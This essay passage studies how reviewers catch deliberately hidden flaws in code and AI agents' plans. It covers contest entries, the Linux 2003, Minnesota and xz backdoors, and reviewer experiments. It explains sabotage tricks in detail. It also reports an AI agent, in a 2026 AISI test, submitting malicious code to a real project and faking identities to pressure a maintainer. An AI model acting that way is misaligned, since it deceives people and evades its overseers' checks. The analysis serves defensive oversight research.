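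The comparison function therefore covered only the first half of each scan. It read each count there as two numbers, a distorted version of the count and a zero. The zeros made no difference, but the distortion compressed the scale so much that counts of 10 and 1,000 came out close together. A host could remove most of the fissile material and add something else that radiated in the second half of the scan. The scan would pass an earlier check, which read the numbers correctly, because its total would be normal. The comparison would then ignore the half that showed the substitution.

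Craver praised the entry because a reader who misses the type mismatch will find nothing else suspicious, since the rest is a standard way of comparing two scans. Each file also makes sense on its own, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could approve both. But the trick depends on C. A language that checks whether two files agree about a type before joining them would reject the program.

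### A flaw with a bounded loop and ordinary arithmetic

Stephen Dolan's runner-up is a harder case for the proposal to restrict plan languages, because it contains almost nothing that such a language would ban. His program takes the difference between the two scans in each bin, squares it and adds up the squares. It also remembers the largest square and subtracts it at the end, so that one freak reading doesn't spoil a good match. If the squares are d₁, …, dₙ and the largest is m, the program reports a match when

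√(d₁ + … + dₙ − m) < threshold.

The loop runs once per bin and then stops. The program also checks both scans for infinite values before it starts.

Suppose there are 1,001 bins. The first square is 10¹⁶ and the other 1,000 are each 1. The correct remainder is 1,000, and its square root is about 31.6. With a threshold of 10, the program should report no match.

However, an 8-byte floating-point number has only 53 binary digits of precision, and around 10¹⁶ it can hold only even whole numbers. When the program adds 1 to 10¹⁶, the exact answer lies halfway between two numbers it can store, and the standard rounding rule returns 10¹⁶. The same happens for each of the other bins, so the total is still 10¹⁶ when the loop ends. Subtracting the largest square leaves 0, and the program reports a match. If the huge square came last, the ones would already have added up to 1,000, so the total would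 be 10¹⁶ + 1,000 and the program would give the right answer.

Craver notes that this only works if the first reading is unrealistically large, which makes it a weak attack on inspectors. It is still quite a strong test of language restrictions, because banning unbounded loops, macros or direct memory access wouldn't remove the flaw. A formal proof could also miss it if the checker's model treats stored numbers as exact. The checker would then prove that the total minus the largest square equals the sum of the other squares, which is true in mathematics but false on the machine. A plan language could avoid this flaw by using exact whole numbers, for example by counting money in cents.

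Stephen Oman, another runner-up, used a trick that would work even with exact numbers. His program divides each count by the length of the scan, which it calculates by subtracting the start time from the end time. If the host sets the computer's clock back during the scan, the length is negative, so every count turns negative and the comparison always passes. Inspection experts told the judges that they couldn't completely rule out such tampering, because the host might have physical custody of the machines. A checker would miss this too if its environment model assumed that the clock never runs backwards.

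### How many tricks simple checks would catch

Horn's site published every entry that the Obfuscated V judges scored, including the weak ones, so the entries are a better sample than a list of winners. In 2020, Wheeler analysed 40 of them, leaving out one whose attack code was missing.

Of these, 25 used one of five types of trick. Nine misused macros, a C feature that replaces one piece of text with another before the compiler reads the program. Seven relied on characters that look alike. Five read or wrote outside the memory reserved for a variable. Two hid working code in what looked like a comment, and two swapped = and ==, as in the 2003 attempt to sabotage Linux.

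Wheeler then chose five countermeasures:

- AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches a program as it runs and reports improper use of memory
- strict limits on macros
- a ban on names that turn into other names or numbers if a reader confuses l with 1 or O with 0
- an editor that colours code, plus automatic reformatting, to expose code hidden in comments
- the warnings of gcc, a widely used C compiler

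Together, the five caught 30 of the 40 samples. A gcc warning about misleading indentation should have caught another but failed, apparently because of a bug in gcc. Wheeler judged that six of the other nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer, for example because of strange formatting or heavy repetition. Of the remaining three, one prepares only part of a table, because its loop uses the size of a different table. Another converts a list of vote totals to the wrong type of number. The third tests twice whether a vote is "n" when it should test for "n" and "N". He thought that further automatic checks could expose all three.

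The programs that misbehave only on election day were no better at evading detection than the rest. The countermeasures caught seven of the nine in his table, and he marked the other two as suspicious. This is encouraging, because a warning about a line of code doesn't depend on the date.

We shouldn't expect these countermeasures to catch three-quarters of real attacks, because Wheeler chose them after studying the 40 samples, two of which he wrote himself. He concedes that this may seem unfair, but says he only wanted to show that a few simple checks can often work. Some of his results are also predictions, since he didn't run AddressSanitizer on every program and estimated what a tool for detecting look-alike names would find if somebody built one.

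He didn't try the checks on honest programs, so there is no false alarm rate here either. It could be high, since many of the samples set off gcc warnings about harmless slips unrelated to the attack. He rightly didn't count those as catches, but a reviewer would have to read them all. He also cites Les Hatton, who tested MISRA C, a strict set of rules for critical software, and found that far too few of its alarms pointed to real faults.

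The biggest problem is that attackers can run the reviewers' checks themselves before submitting anything. According to the Underhanded C Contest's 2007 results page, all the entries honoured that year got past compiler warnings and looked innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting. In the winning program, by Emmanuel Colbus, a wrongly declared clock function sometimes switched on a debugging mode, which wrote the encryption key into the encrypted file. Wheeler suggests keeping the details of some countermeasures secret so that attackers can't rehearse against all of them. That would be awkward for a plan language, because an honest planner needs to know the rules to follow them.

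### Explaining code that everyone knows is malicious

Wheeler also found that the contest's own explanations of four entries were wrong, misleading or incomplete. He sometimes had trouble finding the harmful lines, even though the organisers knew that each program was malicious and had published a summary of how it worked.

The clearest mistake concerns Ryan Cumings's program. The published summary attributed the misplaced votes to a swap of the letter O and the digit 0. The code does contain that swap, but the main fault is a different operation, which assigns all the votes to the first two rows of a table.

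The other three cases are weaker evidence that malicious code is hard to understand. One summary loosely described a confusion of = and ==. Another described code that isn't in the published file, so that entry was dropped from the sample. Travis Fisher's entry is a review-execution mismatch, because the source code is correct and the attack was in a compiler command that the site hadn't recorded. The command redefined a standard test for blank spaces as a test for the letter K.

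Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he went on, and he suggests that training on samples might dramatically improve reviewers. He admits that the attacks may also have become easier because the site listed the hardest entries first.

### What Solidity's designers changed

Solidity's designers have tried changing the language itself, which is a more thorough remedy than adding warnings. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum limits the computation each contract can use, so every run stops, but people have still written underhanded contracts.

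The first Underhanded Solidity Contest took place in 2017. Its judges included Solidity's lead developer, Christian Reitwiessner, according to the rules that Stalder (2017) reposted. Many entrants gave something of their own the name of a built-in value, such as `now`, so that code that seemed to use the built-in value used theirs instead. Reitwiessner, quoted by Wheeler, says the designers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and were still extending them. Another common trick was to send money to a contract without triggering the code that records incoming payments. Reitwiessner called this "quite tricky" to solve through the language itself. The designers also concluded that an automatic logic solver could detect some of the attacks.

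*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reports that Robert Forster won in 2020 with a trick that changed how his code was displayed. His contract lets its owner propose an upgrade that takes effect a month later. He inserted invisible characters that reverse the direction of text, so the screen showed the day and the month in a different order from the one the compiler read, and the upgrade happened much earlier than a reader would expect. Reitwiessner proposed that Solidity forbid such a reversal from continuing past the end of a comment, which would stop this trick completely.

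The 2022 winner, Tynan Richards, exploited a quirk in Solidity's rules. His contract runs a currency exchange and is supposed to give customers seven days' notice before the administrator's fee changes, so that they have time to withdraw. One line both pays out the old fee and sets the new one. Solidity's documentation doesn't specify the order of such steps. In practice they usually run left to right, but in the kind of statement Richards used they run right to left. The new fee therefore takes effect before the old one is paid out, and because it has no upper limit, the administrator can take everything.

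No judge found this without the spoiler file, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022). The judges listed seven other weaknesses in the contract, so reviewers can list many problems and still miss the worst one. Richards was also a specialist who had analysed this behaviour in his thesis at ETH Zurich, according to ChainSecurity's *Beware of Undefined Behavior!* (2022). A fixed order of evaluation would remove the trick. The judges thought a good unit test, or a fuzzer (a tool that tries large numbers of generated inputs), would certainly have found it.

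A restriction can also miss a construct similar to the ones it covers. From version 0.8, Solidity stops a transaction when ordinary arithmetic produces a number too large to store. This check doesn't cover bit shifts, which move a number's binary digits left or right and can also multiply it. William Bowling's 2022 entry used shifts to get around it. The judges said that shifts are rare enough to raise suspicion, so the restriction still helped by pushing the attacker towards a more conspicuous construct.

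The Underhanded Solidity Contest drew 19 submissions in 2022 but only 8 in 2024, of which 4 were valid (Mehta, 2024, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024*). One judge called the low number a testament to the compiler's maturity. Another called the contest disappointing and asked whether the new feature it focused on was safe or the developers had censored themselves. Entrants could use that feature only through low-level code, which few of them knew well, so the drop in good entries doesn't show whether the language has become safer.

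### Tricks that survive a change of language

All the changes to Solidity described so far address tricks that mislead readers about what the program does. In other entries, a reader can understand every step and still not see why the result is harmful.

The 2008 Underhanded C Contest asked for a program that looked correct and blacked out a rectangle in an image, but left some way to recover what was there. John Meacham won with a program that uses a format that stores an image as text, with the brightness of each point written as a number. His program replaces every digit inside the rectangle with 0. A dark point with brightness 8 becomes 0, and a bright one with brightness 200 becomes 000. Both appear black, but anyone who opens the file as text can tell from the number of zeros which points were bright.

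The same steps would leak the same information in any language, even one that allows no loops beyond a single pass through the file. The program would satisfy a specification that requires every point in the rectangle to be black. It would violate one that also requires the output not to depend on what was in the rectangle, which a tester could check by running the program on two pictures that differ only inside the rectangle and comparing the output files. This second rule isn't hard to write or test, but somebody has to realise that a black rectangle can still carry information.

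Adam Caudill and Taylor Hornby started the Underhanded Crypto Contest in 2014 for flaws in cryptography. The first contest had 16 entries, and the winner, again by Meacham, still relied on a language trick. *The Underhanded Crypto Contest*, by Caudill, Hornby and Arcieri, explains that the entry stored a yes-or-no value in a C type meant for small numbers. The runner-up, Gaëtan Leurent, altered a routine that counts the ones in a binary number so that it returns 0 when there are 63 of them. This would be wrong in any language, but a checker could find it easily because "return the number of ones" is a complete specification.

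Both winners of a smaller contest in 2015 are harder to rule out with a specification, because they look like security improvements. Hornby's *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest* explains how they work. Joseph Birr-Pixton changed GnuPG, a program that encrypts and signs messages. Each signature of the type he attacked needs a fresh secret random number. His patch appears to erase that number from memory after use, which is good practice. In one case, though, it erases the number too early, and the program then refills only 32 of its binary digits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all and recover the user's private key.

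Scott Arciszewski's patch addresses a real weakness in a login page, which rejects an unknown username faster than a wrong password and so lets an outsider find out which usernames exist. When the username is unknown, the patch checks the password against a random string so that both rejections take the same time. But the string comes from a predictable generator, and the site reveals some of the generator's other output, so an attacker can work out the string and log in with it.

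A reviewer who doesn't know how much randomness a signature needs, or which generators are predictable, can understand every line of either patch and still approve it. Wheeler concluded that code in fields like cryptography needs deep review by specialists. The same applies to plans such as the storage plan, which looked sensible to anyone who didn't know how the archive behaved.

### Comments that mislead

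Many entries also include comments that make odd code seem reasonable. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a JavaScript contest with 40 entries, who found it easier to skip code that had a good comment above it. Several entrants linked to a programming help site in a comment, as honest programmers often do to explain unusual code.

Jaime Iglesias took second place in the 2020 Solidity contest with a contract that relied on a false comment. The contract allows an upgrade only if the owner has agreed, and it records that agreement at a numbered storage location. In a comment, he attributes the number to a standard formula. It is actually the location of an account's token balance. The administrator knows which account it is and can fake the owner's agreement by sending it tokens. A tool could have exposed the false comment by recomputing the number from the formula.

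Michael Zhu's third-place entry in 2022 is harder to deal with. His contract lets people bid for a digital collectible, and it identifies each sale by combining the collectible's address with the currency's address. Zhu wrote in a comment that no other pair of addresses could realistically produce the same result. That is correct, but the same two addresses produce the same result in either order. A seller can swap them when accepting a bid, and the contract then takes the collectible from the bidder instead of the payment. Checking the comment wouldn't have revealed the flaw, and the comment draws attention to a danger that doesn't exist. Heintel reports the judges' view that readers might easily spot the trick in this simplified form, especially in a contest where they expect one.

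## Open-source cases: malicious changes and how they were found

Unlike contest judges, who know that every entry is malicious, the maintainers who decide which changes a real project accepts mostly read honest work and have no particular reason to suspect the next patch. A few attempts to get harmful code into widely used open-source software are well documented. The most useful detail in each is what first exposed the change, because a reviewer of plans would want to copy that defence.

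### Linux, 2003

In 2003, Linux's developers kept the master copy of the kernel in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also published a clone in an older system, CVS. On 5 November, Larry McVoy of BitMover told the kernel mailing list that somebody had altered a file in the clone directly. *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003) lists three new entries in the file's history under the name of a trusted developer, who denied making them. One entry included an apologetic note about having worked on the wrong file.

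The intruder had added the two lines of C with the single equals sign described earlier. The lines would give any program that used a certain combination of options the powers of root, the account that can do anything on the machine, but they look like a routine check that forbids that combination.

Published accounts differ slightly about what exposed the change. InfoQ's *A Look Back at the Linux Kernel Backdoor* (2013) quotes Jonathan Corbet, who wrote at the time that every genuine change in the clone had a link to the matching change in BitKeeper, but these changes had none and "stood out immediately". In Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), Ed Felten writes that McVoy noticed a change with no pointer to a record of approval.

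In *Re: BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), McVoy describes an earlier step. Every night, BitMover's software computed checksums (short numbers calculated from the contents of files) for its internal copy of the clone and for the public one, and it sent an email if they differed. McVoy says this comparison caught the change. The missing links then confirmed that the change hadn't come through BitKeeper. In none of these accounts does anyone find the change by reading the code.

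People read the code only afterwards. McVoy's first message said the intrusion was "not a big deal" and didn't include the altered lines. He posted them when another developer asked to see them out of curiosity, and within half an hour Chad Kitching pointed out that they looked like a backdoor. McVoy replied that he had missed the single equals sign, even though he had the two lines in front of him and knew that somebody had inserted them without permission. Kitching saw it quickly, but he also knew which lines to check.

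It is unclear whether an ordinary review would have caught the lines. Felten thinks an expert who read them casually would take them for harmless error checking, and only a very careful one would notice the problem. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told the list that the change could not have reached an official release. Developers who merged changes through BitKeeper wouldn't have used the clone, and he said that any emailed patch to a core file would be read and would need an explanation. McVoy was more worried, because he thought a developer working from the clone could have unknowingly sent in a patch that included the extra lines.

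An automatic check of the source code might have done better. Kitching noticed that the next line overwrote the error code that the new lines appeared to set, so the supposed check had no legitimate effect. A tool that reports pointless assignments could have flagged this. Another participant, Richard Johnson, suggested searching the kernel automatically for unusual uses of the record that holds a program's privileges, but he expected a clever programmer to access the record indirectly, in a way the search would miss.

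InfoQ suggests letting only one small security module change a user's privileges and giving the rest of the program a read-only view of them. The malicious line then wouldn't compile, so an attacker would have to alter the security module itself, which people would watch much more closely. A restricted plan language applies the same idea by having very few actions that can change anything important. InfoQ adds that such measures will eventually fail if nobody audits changes before they go into use.

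The checksums worked because the intruder bypassed review. If a maintainer had approved the same two lines, they would have been in both copies and the checksums would have matched. In the same thread, Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, warned that somebody could send Torvalds a small patch presented as a bug fix that opened a security hole. He thought it might get through, especially if it was hidden among other plausible changes and appeared to come from a trusted developer.

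### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something similar on Linux's maintainers without telling them, using patches they called "hypocrite commits". In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020), they explain that they first used a static-analysis tool to find three "immature vulnerabilities" in the kernel, places where only one condition was missing for a security hole to exist. For example, code might be safe only because nothing released a block of memory before the code used it.

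Wu and Lu also found three real but minor bugs and wrote a patch for each. Each patch changed fewer than five lines and fixed its bug at least in part, but also supplied the missing conditions for a vulnerability. They sent the patches from an email account unconnected with their names. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they planned to reveal the flaw at once, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct fix.

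The maintainers therefore saw a short fix for a real bug. The danger came from code that the patch didn't touch, so a maintainer could understand every changed line and still miss it. The storage plan is similar, since deleting the originals is dangerous only because of a setting elsewhere. Making the patch or the plan shorter or clearer wouldn't help a reviewer who reads nothing else.

Wu and Lu also examined 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, to learn why they are hard to catch. They recommended more automatic tools for testing and verifying patches. They also suggested that projects ask contributors to agree not to introduce bugs intentionally, but such an agreement seems unlikely to stop anyone who plans to introduce them.

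The study became notorious because the maintainers hadn't agreed to take part. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers said they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. Any test of review faces this difficulty, since people read differently when they expect sabotage, but it doesn't excuse using volunteers' time without consent. Wu and Lu also hadn't sought ethics approval beforehand. When they later did, the university's review board decided that the project wasn't research on human subjects.

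David Wheeler, whose analysis of contest entries appears above, strongly disagreed. In *Re: Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, Conill (2021) quotes him as saying that the work went "way beyond any ethical boundaries" and that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, had already accepted the paper. The paper's four reviewers placed it in the top 5% of submissions, according to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021). Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it on 26 April 2021 because they had done the research without appropriate consent and approval. In May, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) included an apology for an "inappropriately designed" project.

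### How many of the patches got through

Press reports said that about 60% of the flawed patches got through, but a later commentator said that the maintainers spotted all three. The 60% figure can't come from this experiment, because 60% of three patches is 1.8 patches.

No flawed patch entered the kernel. Wu and Lu wrote in December 2020 that all three patches had stayed in email and that they had checked several versions of Linux to confirm this. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later audited the university's contributions and also found that none of the buggy code had reached the main kernel. The university confirmed the board's findings, apart from one email address missing from its list.

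It is less clear whether the maintainers noticed the flaws themselves. Wu and Lu say they stepped in after a favourable reply, which suggests that the maintainers had missed something, but they describe the procedure in general and don't give the replies to each patch. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* summarises the board's findings differently. It counts five patches, four of them flawed, and says the maintainers rejected those four immediately and on their own initiative.

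These accounts disagree even about the number of patches, and both sides had something to defend. The researchers wanted to show a weakness in the review process, and the board represents the community that runs it. So the claim that no patches were merged is well supported, but the claim that the maintainers spotted them all comes from only one side, and second-hand.

Even with an agreed count, we could learn very little about the catch rate from three patches. Maintainers who catch only 37% of such patches would catch all three about one time in 20. If they had missed all three, their true catch rate could still plausibly be as high as 63%.

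Some of the confusion came from other patches sent by the same university. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* distinguishes the hypocrite commits from nearly 400 bug fixes that the university had submitted since 2018, and from a new batch that aroused suspicion in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches because of that last batch. At the time, Conill complained that the paper didn't identify which patches the researchers had "succeeded in landing", implying that some had landed.

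The clean-up took far more work than the original reviews. The board had to re-review 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Once a contributor is found to have hidden flaws on purpose, reviewers can't trust their earlier work, even if most of it was honest. A company that catches its AI agent submitting one underhanded plan would have the same problem with every plan it had already approved from that agent.

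### xz Utils, 2024

The attacker who put a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools, spent more than two years earning trust before doing any visible harm. Many Linux systems include the xz library, liblzma. On some of them, the server for SSH, the standard program for remote login, also loads liblzma, which allowed the backdoor to let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

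Russ Cox reconstructed the history in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the xz mailing list. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect. From April 2022, accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining about the project's slow progress and urging its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. Cox thinks both accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

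By the end of 2022, the attacker, Jia Tan, had succeeded in getting permission to change the xz code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. From then on, the project had little independent review, because the attacker was one of its two reviewers. Drexler's proposal addresses this in principle by keeping critics separate from planners. But xz also began with an independent reviewer, who gave up part of his role to a contributor who had been useful for a year.

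Some of the preparation was nearly impossible to recognise as an attack. In June 2023, an account called Hans Jansen contributed patches that chose the fastest version of a routine when the program started. The patches also created a place where the backdoor could later attach. Cox points out that the change by itself could have been an innocent improvement. Collin reworked the final commit, and Jia Tan merged it.

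In February 2024, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository inside files for testing the decompression program. The next day they published version 5.6.0, whose release archive contained an altered build script (instructions for turning source code into a working program). Under certain conditions, this script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor about a month later, after noticing "a few odd symptoms" on a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, 2024). SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting problems. A failed login that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. Freund traced the delay to liblzma. He first suspected that somebody had tampered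 with Debian's copy, but found that the project's own releases contained the backdoor. He wrote that he wasn't a security researcher, and The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent.

Users of Red Hat's systems had noticed one of the symptoms earlier, when they began to get Valgrind errors from the library on 4 March. Four days later Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, and then made the real repair by replacing the test files. Jia Tan said that the old files contained random data from their own computer and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. This was plausible, and the people who had reported the errors had no obvious reason to doubt a maintainer who seemed to be fixing them.

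The attack also nearly failed for an unrelated reason. In late February, a developer proposed that a core component of many Linux systems stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The change would apparently have cut the backdoor off from SSH without anyone needing to know that the backdoor existed. A plan language that limits each plan to the tools it needs could provide similar protection, because some attacks rely on tools that the plan doesn't need.

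### Why reading the public source was not enough

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that inspecting the repository in this case would have revealed nothing wrong, because the attacker had split the backdoor between two places.

Most of the malicious code was in the repository, but in compressed test files that a person can't read. These files weren't suspicious because a compression program has to be tested on damaged and unusual files. A note in the repository, written long before Jia Tan arrived, also explained that many of the test files had no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer can normally refuse obfuscated code because it is unreadable, but this project had a good reason to accept unreadable files, and the attacker took advantage of that.

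The script that activated the hidden code in xz was only in the release archives. This was normal, because release archives often contain build files that aren't in the repository. But the attacker had changed this script, and comparing it with the standard version that other projects use would have revealed the change, much as BitMover's checksums revealed one in 2003. The comparison was easier in 2003 because the two copies should have been identical. For xz, somebody would first have had to separate the suspicious differences from the expected ones.

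Some projects responded by no longer using xz's release files, which could differ from its repository. Arch Linux, another Linux system, began building xz from the repository, and the operating system Haiku switched to snapshots of it. This forces an attacker to put any activating script where people can read it. However, readers might not understand the script, and the repository can still contain the unreadable test files.

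The repository also contained a readable piece of sabotage, which apparently got past Collin. On 28 February, Jia Tan put a small typo into a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The build process includes Landlock support only if a tiny test program compiles. The typo ensured that it never would, so xz would always be built without the protection. The project's records list Collin as having committed the change. Cox considers it possible that the attacker forged this, but thinks it more likely that Collin missed the typo.

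An automatic check for this would have been easy to do by running the build on a machine known to have Landlock and confirming that the test found it. But the test was allowed to fail, so nobody had reason to check why it was failing.

The main difficulty for plans is that the short, readable instruction "run the project's build script" would have installed this backdoor. A restricted plan language can guarantee that the instruction runs only once and finishes on time, but not that the script is safe. Either the language must forbid calls to outside code, which would rule out a lot of useful work, or the reviewer must also examine that code, including any data files it might execute.

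### A malicious contribution from an AI agent

An AI agent has also tried to pressure a maintainer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI itself discovered the attempt when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that in several of them the margin between failure and success was narrow.

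### The attacks missing from the record

All these cases are known because somebody found the attack or, in the Minnesota case, because the researchers responsible announced it. Cox describes xz as apparently the first serious *known* attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, but earlier ones may have gone undetected. If the xz backdoor had used less processor time and caused no memory errors, Freund might never have investigated it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks with noticeable side effects.

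Records of known cases aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, because they leave out the attacks that nobody caught. Suppose people have discovered 20 malicious changes. The catch rate is about 91% if two others remain hidden and 10% if 180 do, but the list of known cases is the same either way.

Successful reviews are also missing from the record. When a maintainer rejects an underhanded patch, the patch usually looks like an honest mistake, so the maintainer asks for a correction or ignores it, and nobody records an attack. The Minnesota patches would probably have gone unrecorded too if the researchers hadn't written a paper about them. Attacks that reviewers stop early are less likely to become famous, so it is risky to conclude from xz and the 2003 attempt that reading code is useless and only checksums and luck work.

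Some flaws can't be classified as deliberate or accidental. Felten mentions a serious security bug that appeared in Debian in 2006. A colleague of his concluded that the US National Security Agency probably hadn't planted it, but the bug alone wasn't enough to tell. The 2003 change was easier to classify because it appeared on a server outside the normal process, though nobody knows who made it.

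Auditing old records can fill some of the gaps, and AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. But such an audit is most likely to find attacks that resemble known ones, and it still depends on somebody recognising them. The straightforward way to measure a catch rate is to plant a known number of flaws and count how many of them reviewers find. This requires controlled experiments with many more items than the three Wu and Lu say they sent.

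## Experiments on human reviewers of code and agent plans

Several research groups have planted flaws in code and counted how many developers found them. Others have tested people who supervise AI agents. None of these experiments used a plan written to deceive its reviewers, but they show how much a warning helps and whether a clearer layout leads to better decisions.

### Reviewers with and without a warning

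In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' holidays. The researchers told them the study was about ways to improve code review and didn't mention security.

The code had two versions, and both used input from users without checking it. In the first, which 80 people reviewed, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, so someone could type part of a query instead of an ID and change what the database did. This is SQL injection, a textbook attack. In the second, which 66 people reviewed, the program accepted a quantity without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

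Of the 80 reviewers given code with the injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 given code with the quantity flaw (21%) found it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the injection flaw and 7 more found the quantity flaw. Even after this warning, 60 people (41% of all participants) missed a flaw that takes no special expertise to catch.

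Most of those who found the injection flaw on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security, but most people missed the quantity flaw even after the reminder. Some of them thought the warning referred to an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted to check whether participants were making an effort.

The quantity flaw is also closer to something a plan might contain. The code is short and clear, and looks harmless unless the reader thinks of a negative number. If a plan language required every quantity to be positive, a static check would catch this flaw, which 45 of the 66 reviewers missed.

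The second look also gave people more time, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement. A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions for reviewing code. The 160 lines of code registered users on a website and had two planted flaws. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

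| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| All reviewers | 150 | 55 (37%) | 80 (53%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the tailored checklist and MD5, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

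The paper says that people who were told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, which sounds larger than the change in the catch rate. Of the 33 reviewers who didn't get the instruction, 8 (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 (72%) who did. The catch rate therefore rose about threefold, which is still a very large effect for a sentence of instructions.

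More surprisingly, the checklists added no significant benefit, even though the tailored one had only seven items, all relevant to the code, and two of them pointed to the planted flaws. Some participants said they ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others read it but didn't know enough to use it. One hadn't known how weak MD5 was and had judged it "a good choice".

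A checklist is like a specification that a person has to apply. The reviewer had to notice MD5, know that it was weak and decide to object. A program that enforces a ban on MD5 would find it every time, whatever the reviewer knew. The password leak is somewhat harder to ban, because a checker would have to follow the password through the program to the log file, but somebody could write that rule once and reuse it.

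Specialists may do much better than these averages. Ahead of the experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to read the code before looking at the checklist, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to establish a catch rate, but their success fits Wheeler's advice to have specialists review code in difficult fields.

Every participant in both experiments reviewed flawed code, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate for harmless code. A warning might make people reject more harmless code, which would offset some of its benefit in practice, because most code and plans are harmless.

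The reviewers who received no warning are probably closer to ordinary practice. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers what they focused on when reviewing code. Only 9 mentioned security, although most of the 182 worked on software where it mattered. When later asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it. People asked to approve an agent's plan may also believe that they check for harm when they mostly check whether the plan will accomplish the task.

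### Flaws that escaped review in a real project

Experiments with planted flaws can cover only a few kinds of flaw. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, covered many more by examining past reviews from the open-source operating system Chromium OS. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved code that contributed to a flaw discovered later. The results varied widely by type of flaw, as this selection shows.

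| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as of the memory needed | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |
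| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

These shares aren't true catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups separately. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow", "race" and the names of several dangerous functions. The search probably favoured flaws with well-known names. They found the failures through the project's bug tracker, which can't include flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Still, these methods seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 95% and 5%.

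Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to read. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function or a miscalculated size from a few lines, but may have to follow a resource through several files to see that the program uses it after releasing it. Some unchecked inputs become apparent only when the program runs.

Many of the flaws that reviewers caught are also the easiest for a plan language to prevent automatically. A language can leave out dangerous functions and release resources by itself, which would save reviewers time but stop relatively few of the flaws they now miss. It would help more with the use of resources after their release, since many languages already prevent most errors of this kind in memory. Access control is harder to automate because someone has to specify who should see a customer's records.

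Reviewers were also more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories and, more surprisingly, when they had done more reviews. The study can't show the reason for the second result, but experienced reviewers may get harder changes or read faster.

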